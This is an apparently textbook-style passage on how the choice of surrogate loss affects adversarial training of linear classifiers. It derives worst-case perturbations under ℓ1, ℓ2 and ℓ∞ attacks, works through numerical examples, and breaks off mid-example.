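# How the choice of surrogate loss changes adversarial training of linear classifiers

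## Linear classifiers, attacks and surrogate losses

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by multiplying each feature by a fixed weight, adding the results and taking the sign of the total. Logistic regression and the support vector machine both produce such classifiers. Deliberate changes to an input can make them misclassify it. Spammers discovered early that small edits to the text of an email could get it past a filter, as Zou, Frei and Gu (2021) recount in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*. Researchers later found the same weakness in neural networks that classify images, where changes too slight to see can make nearly every prediction wrong.

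Adversarial training is a common defense against attacks. It fits the classifier to the worst version of each training example that an attacker could produce within a set limit. A surrogate loss measures how bad each version is, and several such losses are in common use. With a linear classifier, one can work out exactly how changing the loss affects the result, which is rarely possible with a neural network.

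### Margins and attacks

An input is a vector x of d numbers, its correct label y is +1 or −1, and the classifier's weights form a vector w. The classifier predicts the sign of the weighted sum w·x. The margin of an example is m = y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. A margin of zero or less counts as a mistake. Clean error is the probability of a mistake on a new, unperturbed example from the same distribution as the training data.

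The attacker may add to the input any perturbation δ whose size ‖δ‖ is at most ε, the attack budget. The label does not change. The choice of norm is part of the definition of the attack, as Zhao (2026) stresses in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε at once, while the ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the change to ε. Robust error is the probability that at least one allowed perturbation makes the classifier wrong. Because δ = 0 is always allowed, robust error is never lower than clean error.

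A linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1) gives the example x = (0.5, 0.4), labeled +1, a margin of 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the prediction is correct. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 can lower the first coordinate to 0.25 and raise the second to 0.65. The margin drops to 0.5 − 0.65 = −0.15 and the prediction flips, so the example adds to the robust error but not to the clean error. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker can lower the margin only to 0.3, and the prediction stays correct. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.25 also fails, because the decision boundary is about 0.27 away from x in Euclidean distance, compared with 0.2 in the ℓ∞ norm.

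Over a whole population, a classifier can have a very low clean error and a very high robust error. Zhao describes data with one strong feature and many weak ones. As an illustration, suppose the first feature equals the label y 95% of the time and −y otherwise, and each of 900 other features is normally distributed with mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1. A classifier that sums the weak features has a clean error of about 0.1%, because their noise averages out. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.2 can shift all 900 against the label, which raises the robust error to about 99.9%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has an error of 5% with or without this attack.

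### Why training does not count errors

Gradient descent cannot minimize the obvious training objective, the number of mistakes on the sample, because that number is piecewise constant in w. A small change to w usually moves no example across the boundary, and when one does cross, the count jumps. The gradient is therefore zero wherever it exists, as Frank (2025) points out in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*. The number of robust mistakes is also piecewise constant, with jumps at different values of w.

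Searching without gradients can take a lot of computation. If some w classifies every training example correctly, efficient algorithms can find one. Otherwise, finding the w with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. The problem can remain hard even if a mediocre classifier is enough. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) proves that it is NP-hard to find a linear classifier that is right on a fraction 1/2 + c of the examples, even when a very simple rule is right on all but a tiny fraction c of them. The rule checks whether several yes-or-no features all have given values, and some linear classifier (with an intercept) matches it. Always predicting the more common label is already right on at least half of the examples.

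Minimizing the 0-1 loss exactly is hard in general because of the number of features. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (He and Little, 2023) gives an algorithm that, for a fixed number D of features, finds the exact minimum for N examples in time that grows as N to the power D + 1. With 150 examples and three features, the algorithm takes at most 1.2 seconds. With 20 features and the same number of examples, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁴⁵ steps.

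Training replaces the error count with a surrogate loss φ, a function of the margin, and minimises its average over the sample. Zhong (2025) notes in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* that most learning algorithms make a similar substitution because the target loss is too hard to optimise or not smooth enough.

Convexity is the most useful property a surrogate can have. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never goes below the graph, and every local minimum of such a function is global. In the classic account, *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006), Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe observe that the average loss is convex in w when φ is convex and the score is linear in w. Standard optimisation methods then apply.

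### Six losses

| Loss | Formula φ(m) | Convex | Decreasing | Bounds | φ(−2) | φ(0) | φ(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −m | yes | everywhere | none | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | yes | until m = 1, then flat | below only, by 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) | yes | everywhere | below only, by 0 | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Exponential | e⁻ᵐ | yes | everywhere | below only, by 0 | 7.39 | 1 | 0.14 |
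| Ramp | min(1, max(0, (1 − m)/2)) | no | from m = −1 to 1, flat outside | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + eᵐ) | no | everywhere | 0 and 1 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.12 |

None of these losses increases with the margin, but they differ in how steeply they fall and where. The linear loss has the same slope everywhere, so raising the margin by 0.1 reduces the loss equally for an example that is already safe and one that is badly wrong. The hinge loss, used by the support vector machine, has that same slope up to a margin of 1 and is flat beyond that. The logistic loss is a smooth version of the hinge loss, nearly a straight line for large negative margins and nearly flat for large positive ones. The exponential loss, used by AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak rules into one classifier, gets steeper without limit as the margin falls. For inputs of the same size, its gradient with respect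 to w is about 148 times as large for an example at margin −5 as for one at margin 0.

The ramp and sigmoid losses level off on both sides, so the loss on an example is at most 1, however badly it is misclassified, but neither loss is convex. The formulas here follow the corrigendum to *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020).

Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) study the linear loss in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* in the form 1 − m, a hinge without the clamp at zero, and call it "unhinged". The added 1 does not affect which w is best. The linear loss has no lower bound. If some w has a positive average margin on the sample, scaling it up lowers the loss indefinitely, so no minimum exists. Training with the linear loss therefore needs a limit on the size of w. Van Rooyen and colleagues cap its Euclidean length, and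 Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, cap each coordinate at some value W.

The shapes of these losses matter even without an attack, as three data points show. Suppose there is a single feature, with two examples at x = 1 labelled +1 and one at x = 10 labelled −1. Any positive w makes one mistake and any negative w makes two. The total hinge loss is smallest at w = −0.1, where it is 2.2, compared with 3 at w = 0 and more for every positive w. Minimizing the hinge loss therefore gives the worse classifier, because the faraway example outweighs the two near ones. Minimizing the linear, logistic or exponential loss also leads to a negative w. The total ramp loss is smallest at every w of 1 or more, where it is 1 and the classifier gets two of the three examples right. But the ramp loss is not convex, and it has a local minimum at w = −0.1, with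 a total of 1.1, to which gradient descent from w = 0 leads.

### The adversarial empirical risk

Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the average. For a sample of n examples it solves

min over w of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of φ(yᵢ w·(xᵢ + δᵢ)).

The adversarial empirical risk is the average of the inner maxima. The attacker chooses a separate perturbation δᵢ for each example after seeing w, and the outer minimisation looks for the w with the lowest resulting risk. Chen and colleagues use this objective with the linear loss. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) uses it with the logistic loss, written as a sum instead of an average. For neural networks, the inner maximum usually can't be computed exactly, so practitioners approximate it. For a linear classifier and a decreasing loss, it has an exact solution because the attacker only has to make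 the margin as small as possible. In the two-feature example above, the ℓ∞ attack with budget 0.25 raises the hinge loss from 0.4 to 1.15 and the logistic loss from 0.44 to 0.77.

Adversarial training minimizes the adversarial empirical risk, but its goal is low robust error on fresh data. Papers often report clean error alongside robust error or in its place. The hinge and exponential losses are never negative and are at least 1 wherever the classifier makes a mistake, and the same is true of the logistic loss after division by ln 2. The population average of the worst-case loss is therefore an upper bound on robust error. Lowering this bound is useful, but Zou and colleagues warn that the w that minimizes it need not minimize robust error. Calibration and consistency concern when the two minimizers coincide. A finite sample adds a further gap, between the average over the training examples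 and the average over the population.

Some papers report clean loss, which is different from both clean error and robust error. The "gap" in the title of Chen and colleagues' paper, for example, is a difference in average linear loss on unperturbed test data. This loss can rise without the classifier getting more labels wrong.

### Why scale matters

Multiplying the weight vector w by ten also multiplies every weighted sum by ten without changing its sign, so no prediction changes on clean or perturbed inputs. Clean error and robust error therefore stay the same. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) uses this invariance to consider only weight vectors of length 1 when the objective is the error itself.

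The surrogate losses have no such invariance. In the two-feature example, when the clean margin goes from 0.6 to 6, the linear loss falls from −0.6 to −6, the hinge loss from 0.4 to 0 and the logistic loss from 0.44 to 0.002. When the margin after the attack goes from −0.15 to −1.5, the hinge loss rises from 1.15 to 2.5, the exponential loss from 1.16 to 4.48 and the ramp loss from 0.575 to its cap of 1. Comparing the surrogate losses of two classifiers is therefore not very informative unless their weights are of similar size. The gap that Chen and colleagues measure is proportional to their cap W, so doubling the cap doubles the gap without changing any label.

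The scale of w also affects training. Suppose some w keeps every training example at a positive margin even after the attack. Under the logistic loss, making that w longer always lowers the risk, so no finite w minimizes it. Feng and Paudice prove that, in the ℓ∞ case, gradient descent with any constant step size then makes w grow without bound while its direction converges. The length of w grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps t. Only the direction affects predictions, and it converges slowly, with an error of order ln ln t / ln t.

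A limit on the size of w determines which part of the loss curve the training examples fall on. If the limit is so tight that no margin can reach 1, the hinge loss equals 1 − m on every example and selects the same classifier as the linear loss. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a support vector machine with a strong enough penalty on the length of w. If the limit is loose enough for w to become very large, nearly every example falls on one of the flat ends of the ramp or sigmoid loss, where the loss is close to 0 or 1. The average loss is then close to the fraction of examples misclassified, and it changes almost in steps as w changes direction.

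## Solving for the worst-case perturbation

As written, the adversarial empirical risk asks for a separate search over perturbations for every training example. With a linear classifier, one subtraction replaces the search. For any loss φ that never increases with the margin,

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of φ(y w·(x + δ)) = φ(y w·x − ε‖w‖*).

The dual norm of the weights, ‖w‖*, is the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has norm at most 1. The robust margin, y w·x − ε‖w‖*, is the margin that remains after the worst allowed attack.

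### Deriving the formula

The margin of the perturbed example is y w·x + y w·δ, and the attacker controls only the second term. Since φ never increases, the attacker wants y w·δ to be as negative as possible. Zou and colleagues start from the same observation. This reasoning does not require φ to be convex, so the formula also holds for the ramp and sigmoid losses. Where a loss is flat, as the hinge loss is above a margin of 1, several perturbations may maximize the loss, and the one that gives the smallest margin is always among them.

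Hölder's inequality limits how negative y w·δ can get. The inequality is |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Since the attacker must keep ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, y w·δ can't fall below −ε‖w‖_q. The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute weights) and ℓ∞ (the largest absolute weight) are duals of each other.

It remains to find a perturbation that reaches this bound. Zou and colleagues give one, with coordinates

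δⱼ = −ε y sgn(wⱼ) |wⱼ|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^(q−1),

where sgn is the sign. Multiplying each δⱼ by wⱼ and adding up gives w·δ = −ε y ‖w‖_q. Another factor of y turns this into −ε‖w‖_q, because y² = 1. The perturbation also stays within the budget. Since (q − 1)p = q, the p-th powers of its coordinates add up to exactly ε^p. This check covers finite p above 1. For p = ∞ the formula moves every coordinate with a nonzero weight by exactly ε, and for p = 1 the attacker spends the whole budget on one coordinate with the largest absolute weight. If w is zero, every perturbation leaves the margin at zero.

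The same argument works for other norms, because the definition of the dual norm gives the bound, and in finitely many dimensions some perturbation always reaches it. An intercept b adds yb to the margin both before and after the attack, so it does not change the worst-case perturbation. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) includes an intercept in its derivations for the hinge and logistic losses. In that paper, the linear classifier is the last layer of a neural network, and the attacker perturbs the features it takes as input.

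### An example with three norms

Suppose w = (3, −4), x = (1, 0.2), y = +1 and the perturbation budget is 0.4. The margin before perturbation is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2.

| Attack norm | Worst perturbation | Drop in margin | δ in the example | Robust margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight | ε × largest absolute weight | (0, 0.4) | 2.2 − 1.6 = 0.6 |
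| ℓ2 | −εy w/‖w‖₂ | ε × Euclidean length of w | (−0.24, 0.32) | 2.2 − 2.0 = 0.2 |
| ℓ∞ | −εy sgn(wⱼ) in every coordinate | ε × sum of absolute weights | (−0.4, 0.4) | 2.2 − 2.8 = −0.6 |

Computing the margins at the perturbed points gives the same results. The ℓ2 attack moves x to (0.76, 0.52), where the margin is 2.28 − 2.08 = 0.2. The ℓ∞ attack moves it to (0.6, 0.6), where the margin is 1.8 − 2.4 = −0.6 and the prediction is wrong. The ℓ2 attack changes the second coordinate more because its weight is larger in magnitude, while the ℓ∞ attack changes both coordinates by the full 0.4.

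The gap between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks widens with the number of features. In the earlier example with 900 weak features, the classifier that adds them up has an average margin of 90 with a standard deviation of 30. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 reduces the margin by 0.2 × 900 = 180, so nearly every prediction fails. An ℓ2 budget of 0.2 reduces it by only 0.2 × 30 = 6, and the error rises from about 0.1% to about 0.3%. In general, if the absolute weights average a over d features, an ℓ∞ attacker can move the score by εad without moving any single feature by more than ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use this growth with d to argue that linear behavior in high dimensions is enough to make a model vulnerable.

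### What follows for training and error

The best perturbation depends on w, ε and y, but not on φ or x. The same attack is therefore optimal against the hinge, logistic, exponential, ramp, sigmoid and linear losses, as long as the weights are the same. Training with different losses usually produces different weights, and therefore different attacks. For given weights, the attack moves all positive examples by the same vector and all negative examples by its opposite. In the ℓ2 case above, it moves every positive example by (−0.24, 0.32) and every negative one by (0.24, −0.32).

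This applies even to examples that the classifier already gets wrong. The attacker pushes them further to the wrong side, which can raise the surrogate loss but not the number of errors. Finding the shortest move to the decision boundary is a slightly different problem. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) quotes a formula for it, due to Melachrinoudis, that has the same form but uses the sign of the score in place of the label. The two directions agree on correctly classified examples, but on a misclassified example the shortest move to the boundary leads toward the correct side, opposite to the worst-case attack.

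The length of that shortest move is |w·x|/‖w‖*. For the example in the table it is 0.55 in the ℓ1 norm, 0.44 in ℓ2 and about 0.31 in ℓ∞, so with a budget of 0.4 only the ℓ∞ attack succeeds. In general, some allowed perturbation causes a mistake exactly when the robust margin is zero or less. The robust 0-1 loss is therefore the ordinary 0-1 loss with its threshold moved from 0 to ε‖w‖*, and the robust error is the probability that y w·x ≤ ε‖w‖*.

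Putting the formula into the adversarial empirical risk gives

(1/n) Σᵢ φ(yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖*).

If φ is convex and never increases, this objective is convex in w. To prove it, write r(w) for the robust margin of one example, and take two weight vectors v and w and a number t between 0 and 1. The clean margin is linear in the weights, so its value at tv + (1 − t)w is the same mixture of its values at v and w. By the triangle inequality, the dual norm of the mixture is at most t‖v‖* + (1 − t)‖w‖*. Subtracting ε times the norm gives

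r(tv + (1 − t)w) ≥ t r(v) + (1 − t) r(w).

Because φ never increases, applying it to both sides reverses the inequality. The convexity of φ then gives

φ(r(tv + (1 − t)w)) ≤ φ(t r(v) + (1 − t) r(w)) ≤ t φ(r(v)) + (1 − t) φ(r(w)),

which is the definition of convexity for a single example. An average of convex functions is convex, so the whole objective is too. For the ramp and sigmoid losses the last step fails, and the attack does nothing to repair their lack of convexity.

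The objective can have kinks even when φ is smooth, because the ℓ1 norm has a kink wherever a weight is zero. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025) avoid these kinks by replacing the norm with an extra variable constrained to be at least as large as the norm.

### From logistic regression to other losses

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the formula for logistic regression under an ℓ∞ attack. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) had earlier given a closed-form solution to an attack of this kind for the hinge loss. It used this solution to alternate between displacing the training points and fitting an ordinary support vector machine to them.

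Goodfellow and colleagues propose the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. This approximates the worst-case perturbation for a neural network, but it is exact for logistic regression, where the gradient is a negative number times yw and therefore has the same signs as −yw. With ε = 0.25 and pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack raised the error of their logistic regression from 1.6% to 99% on the task of distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s.

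Their printed training objective has a sign error for negative examples. It multiplies the penalty ε‖w‖₁ by the label, so when y = −1 the attack lowers the loss. The penalty should be subtracted from the margin whatever the label. With w = (3, −4) again, x = (0.2, 1), y = −1 and a budget of 0.4, the clean margin is 3.4 and the logistic loss is 0.03. The correct robust margin is 0.6, with a loss of 0.44, but the printed formula gives a margin of 6.2 and a loss of 0.002.

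A different problem arises when the loss has a flat part. Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) prove that the gradient sign method is exact for linear models under ℓ∞ attacks, and state the result for any convex loss that never increases. But their argument requires a nonzero gradient. The hinge loss has zero gradient at a margin of 2.2, so the sign method leaves the input unchanged and gives a loss of 0, while the true worst case in the table has a margin of −0.6 and a hinge loss of 1.6. The logistic loss, which they focus on, is never flat. For the hinge loss, it is safer to use the signs of −yw directly, which also makes multi-step gradient attacks unnecessary.

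### A loss that rises again

For labels of ±1, the squared loss (y − w·x)² equals (1 − m)², where m is the margin. This loss is convex, but it falls only until m = 1 and then rises, so it penalizes a prediction for being too confidently correct. The attacker may therefore gain by raising the margin.

The attack is still easy to solve because it reduces to a search along a single interval. As the perturbation ranges over the whole budget, the change in the score takes every value between −ε‖w‖* and ε‖w‖*. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) uses this reduction for ℓ2 attacks. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the two ends, so the worst-case value of a convex loss is the larger of its values with the score shifted up and down by ε‖w‖*. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear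 regression*, including for infinite-dimensional inputs. A loss that is neither convex nor monotone may have its maximum inside the interval, but the search is still one-dimensional.

For squared loss the larger of the two values is

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖*)².

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculate the population average of the worst-case squared loss under an ℓ2 attack when the features and noise are normally distributed. If S is the average squared error without an attack, the average worst-case loss is S + 2√(2/π) ε‖w‖₂√S + ε²‖w‖₂². The middle term comes from the average absolute error, which for a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation.

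Maximizing squared loss is the right attack in regression, where y is a quantity to predict and an error in either direction is bad. In classification, it can fail badly. The example in the table has a margin of 2.2, which the ℓ∞ attacker can move anywhere from −0.6 to 5. Squared loss is 2.56 at −0.6 and 16 at 5, so an attacker who maximizes it makes the correct prediction more confident, even though another allowed perturbation would have flipped the prediction. The squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m)², never increases as the margin m grows, so the original formula applies to it without change.

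### Three or more classes

With K classes, a linear classifier has a weight vector for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, where the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. With two classes, this is the logistic loss of a single margin, so the attack that maximizes the loss also minimizes the margin. With three classes, the loss depends on two margins, one for each incorrect class, so the perturbation that maximizes it may not cause a mistake even when another perturbation would.

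*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two features and three classes, whose scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), so the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and class 1 is correct. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8.

To maximize cross-entropy, the attacker chooses δ = (0, 0.8). This moves the input to (0, −0.2) and lowers the correct score to 0.2, while both rivals stay at 0. The loss rises from 0.55 to 0.97, but the prediction is still correct. An attacker who aims only at class 3 chooses δ = (0.8, 0.8)/√2, about (0.57, 0.57). The scores become 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier predicts class 3. The cross-entropy is only 0.92, because the move that raises the score of class 3 lowers that of class 2. In this example, for every budget between 1/√2 (about 0.71) and 1, some perturbation causes an error,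 but the cross-entropy attack leaves the correct class ahead.

More classes can make the mismatch worse. If 100 classes are almost equally likely, the correct class can rank first with a probability just over 1%, and the cross-entropy is then close to 4.6. If the correct class has a probability of 49% and one other class has 51%, the prediction is wrong but the cross-entropy is only 0.71.

The remedy is to target each wrong class in turn. For a wrong class j and correct class y, the lead of j over y is (wⱼ − w_y)·x, and the best attack raises it by ε‖wⱼ − w_y‖*. This is the two-class formula applied to the difference of two weight vectors. The attacker repeats this for all K − 1 wrong classes and keeps the perturbation that gives the largest lead. If that lead is positive, the classifier makes a mistake. In the example, the leads of classes 2 and 3 both start at −1 and rise by 0.8 × √2 ≈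 1.13, so both become positive. Robey and colleagues prove that, for any classifier, maximizing the lead over all wrong classes and all allowed perturbations finds an error whenever one exists. For nonlinear classifiers, though, each of these maximizations can be hard.

Maximizing the largest lead by gradient ascent is slightly less reliable than attacking each class separately. The largest of several linear functions is convex, and gradient ascent on a convex function can end at a local maximum that isn't the highest. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) reports a million trials of an ordinary gradient attack on linear classifiers with three classes. The attack succeeded 96.16% of the time with two starting points per trial, while attacking each class separately always succeeded.

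Some of the earlier results carry over to training with several classes. The multiclass hinge loss depends only on the largest lead of a wrong class over the correct one, so *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* obtains an exact formula by adding ε‖wⱼ − w_y‖* to each lead. Cross-entropy has no such formula, but the paper gives an upper bound by raising every lead by its own maximum at once. In the three-class example, the bound is 1.19 and the true maximum is 0.97, because no single perturbation can maximize the leads of both wrong classes.

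Robust cross-entropy is nevertheless convex in the weights. The loss is convex in the weights for each fixed perturbation, and the maximum of convex functions is convex, a fact that *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) relies on. The same argument covers squared loss.

### Inputs with a limited range

Pixel values and many other features have a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. If the attacker must stay within this range, the drop in the margin depends on where the example lies. Under an ℓ∞ attack, each coordinate moves independently by ε in the direction that lowers the margin, or to the edge of the range if that is closer.

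Suppose the classifier has weights (3, −4) and an intercept of 2.5, and the input x = (0.1, 0.2) has label +1. The margin is 0.3 − 0.8 + 2.5 = 2. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, an unrestricted attack subtracts 2.8 and flips the prediction. If features cannot go below 0, the first feature can fall by only 0.1, so the restricted attack subtracts 0.3 + 1.6 = 1.9 and leaves a margin of 0.1. For an input at (1, 0.2), the restricted attack can still subtract the full 2.8. Even with the restriction, the smallest margin gives the worst case for every decreasing loss, and the objective is convex when φ is convex. Using ε‖w‖* despite the restriction overstates the worst-case loss, because it allows perturbations outside the valid range.

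Under an ℓ2 attack, the coordinates share one budget, so clipping a perturbation after computing it can leave some of the budget unused. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) notes that the main attack methods of the time clipped their perturbed inputs to the allowed range in this way. For x = (0.1, 0.2) and an ℓ2 budget of 0.4, clipping changes the perturbation from (−0.24, 0.32) to (−0.1, 0.32), which lowers the margin from 2 to 0.42. The best attack uses the leftover budget on the second feature, giving a perturbation of about (−0.1, 0.39) and a margin of 0.15. Clipping is harmless under ℓ∞ because one coordinate's unused budget can't be transferred to another.

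The shortest move to the boundary within the range has no simple formula, as *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) points out. The method in *Formal Guarantees* still computes it exactly, in time proportional to d log d for d features, about as long as sorting them. If no point in the range crosses the boundary, the attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) moves to the corner of the range nearest the boundary. For ℓ1 attacks, *Mind the box* (2021) gives an exact rule for the largest change in the score. The attacker goes through the features from the largest absolute weight to the smallest, pushing each one to the edge of its range until the budget runs out.

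## What the shifted margin does to each loss

For given weights, the worst attack lowers every training example's margin by the same amount, ε‖w‖*. How much this raises the loss, and on which examples, depends on the loss used. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) shows that nonlinear losses can behave very differently from the linear loss. Much of the difference comes from the slope of the loss at the robust margin.

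### Slope and penalty

Let mᵢ be the clean margin of example i, rᵢ = mᵢ − ε‖w‖* its robust margin, and sᵢ = −φ′(rᵢ) the steepness of the loss there, which is never negative. Let v be the gradient of the dual norm. For an ℓ2 attack, v is w divided by its length, and for an ℓ∞ attack it contains the signs of the weights. A step of gradient descent on the adversarial empirical risk then moves w in the direction

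(1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ (yᵢxᵢ − εv).

The term yᵢxᵢ raises the example's clean margin, and −εv shrinks the weights. Both terms are multiplied by sᵢ. Ordinary regularization instead adds a penalty λ‖w‖* to the average loss, which contributes −λv to every step regardless of the margins.

| Loss | Worst-case loss on one example | s at r = −2 | s at r = 0 | s at r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −m + ε‖w‖* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
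| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m + ε‖w‖*) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w‖*)) | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Exponential | exp(ε‖w‖*) × exp(−m) | 7.39 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Ramp | min(1, max(0, (1 − m + ε‖w‖*)/2)) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + exp(m − ε‖w‖*)) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) describes the same difference geometrically. The robust margin equals ‖w‖* times (D − ε), where D is the example's distance from the decision boundary in the attack norm, counted as negative on the wrong side. The attack therefore moves every example a distance ε toward the wrong side. Weight decay, the paper's term for a penalty on the size of w, doesn't change the distances. It changes ‖w‖*, which sets how sharply the loss responds to them.

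### Linear and exponential losses

The linear loss has slope 1 everywhere, so ε‖w‖* becomes an ordinary penalty. The objective is

−w·u + ε‖w‖*,

where u, the label-weighted mean, is the average of yᵢxᵢ over the sample. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) uses this form for ℓ∞ attacks, with an ℓ1 penalty. The data enter only through u, which makes a closed-form solution possible.

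Under the exponential loss, the shift multiplies the risk. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, write the adversarial loss as a sum of terms exp(−mᵢ + ε‖w‖*). All the terms share the factor exp(ε‖w‖*), so the adversarial risk is the clean risk times that factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(adversarial risk) = ln(clean risk) + ε‖w‖*.

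Adversarial training with the exponential loss is the same as minimizing the sum of the logarithm of the clean risk and an ordinary penalty of strength ε. The attack increases the slopes of all examples by the same factor, so their relative influence does not change.

Therefore, if two weight vectors have the same dual norm, the attack cannot change which of them has the lower linear or exponential risk, but it can change which has the lower hinge risk. Suppose yᵢxᵢ is (1, 3) for one example and (1, 0.5) for another. Without an attack, w = (1, 0) has an average hinge loss of 0 and w = (0, 1) has 0.25. Both vectors have norm 1, so an attack with budget 1 lowers all the margins by 1. The average losses become 1 and 0.75, so w = (0, 1) now has the lower loss.

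### Hinge and logistic losses

The shift moves the corner of the hinge loss from a clean margin of 1 to 1 + ε‖w‖*. Examples beyond the new corner contribute nothing to the objective or its gradient. If 30% of the training examples have a robust margin below 1, the hinge loss penalizes ‖w‖* at a rate of 0.3ε, compared with ε under the linear loss.

*Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen, 2026) uses this property to speed up training. Its method identifies examples whose allowed perturbations must all lie on one side of the line where the margin is 1. If they all lie where the margin is above 1, the solver can drop the example without changing the solution. If they all lie on the other side, the example's loss has a constant slope, so the solver no longer has to work out the example's influence.

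The logistic loss has no corner. Its slope has magnitude 1/(1 + exp(rᵢ)), so an example's influence on the weights shrinks gradually as its robust margin rᵢ grows. At a robust margin of 5, the magnitude is about 0.007. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the penalty can therefore start to disappear once predictions are confident enough. An ordinary ℓ1 penalty doesn't, so they considered it more pessimistic. They also warned that the penalty isn't guaranteed to disappear, and that adversarial training makes underfitting worse in a model that already underfits.

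Galloway and colleagues disagreed. They trained logistic regression on the same task, telling handwritten 3s from 7s, against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.25, and found that the penalty did not disappear on its own. For much of the training, the examples stayed on the nearly straight part of the loss, where the shift acts like an added ℓ1 penalty. The final classifier's error was about 4% on clean examples and about 29% under attack.

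The penalty can fade only if the data are robustly separable, meaning that some w gives every training example a positive robust margin. Lengthening that w then drives every slope toward zero. Otherwise, every w leaves at least one example with a robust margin of zero or less, where the logistic slope is at least 1/2, so the total pull is never below ε/(2n). The 29% error was on test images, but it suggests that the training images weren't robustly separable either. If they weren't, the result is consistent with the warning from Goodfellow and colleagues.

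The shift's penalty on the weights fades together with the pull toward yᵢxᵢ, which limits the effect of the fading. On robustly separable data, the adversarial shift never stops the weights from growing. An ordinary penalty eventually does, because its pull stays constant while the pull from the data weakens.

The same experiments allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. At a clean error of about 4%, Galloway and colleagues measured an error under attack of 29% with adversarial training, 43% with an ℓ1 penalty and 64% with an ℓ2 penalty. A much stronger ℓ1 penalty reduced the error under attack to 25%, so an ordinary penalty can do at least as well as adversarial training on this measure. However, the researchers distrusted such single figures, and showed that changing a few pixels could make the adversarially trained classifier no more accurate than guessing.

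### Four examples under four losses

A small example shows how these slopes lead to different classifiers. Suppose yᵢxᵢ is (1, 0.5) for three training examples and (−1, 0.5) for the fourth. The first feature predicts the wrong label a quarter of the time, while the second is half as large but always predicts the right one. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, and each weight can be at most W in absolute value.

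None of the four convex losses leads to a negative weight here. For nonnegative weights, the robust margins are

- 0.6w₁ + 0.1w₂ for the first three examples
- −1.4w₁ + 0.1w₂ for the fourth.

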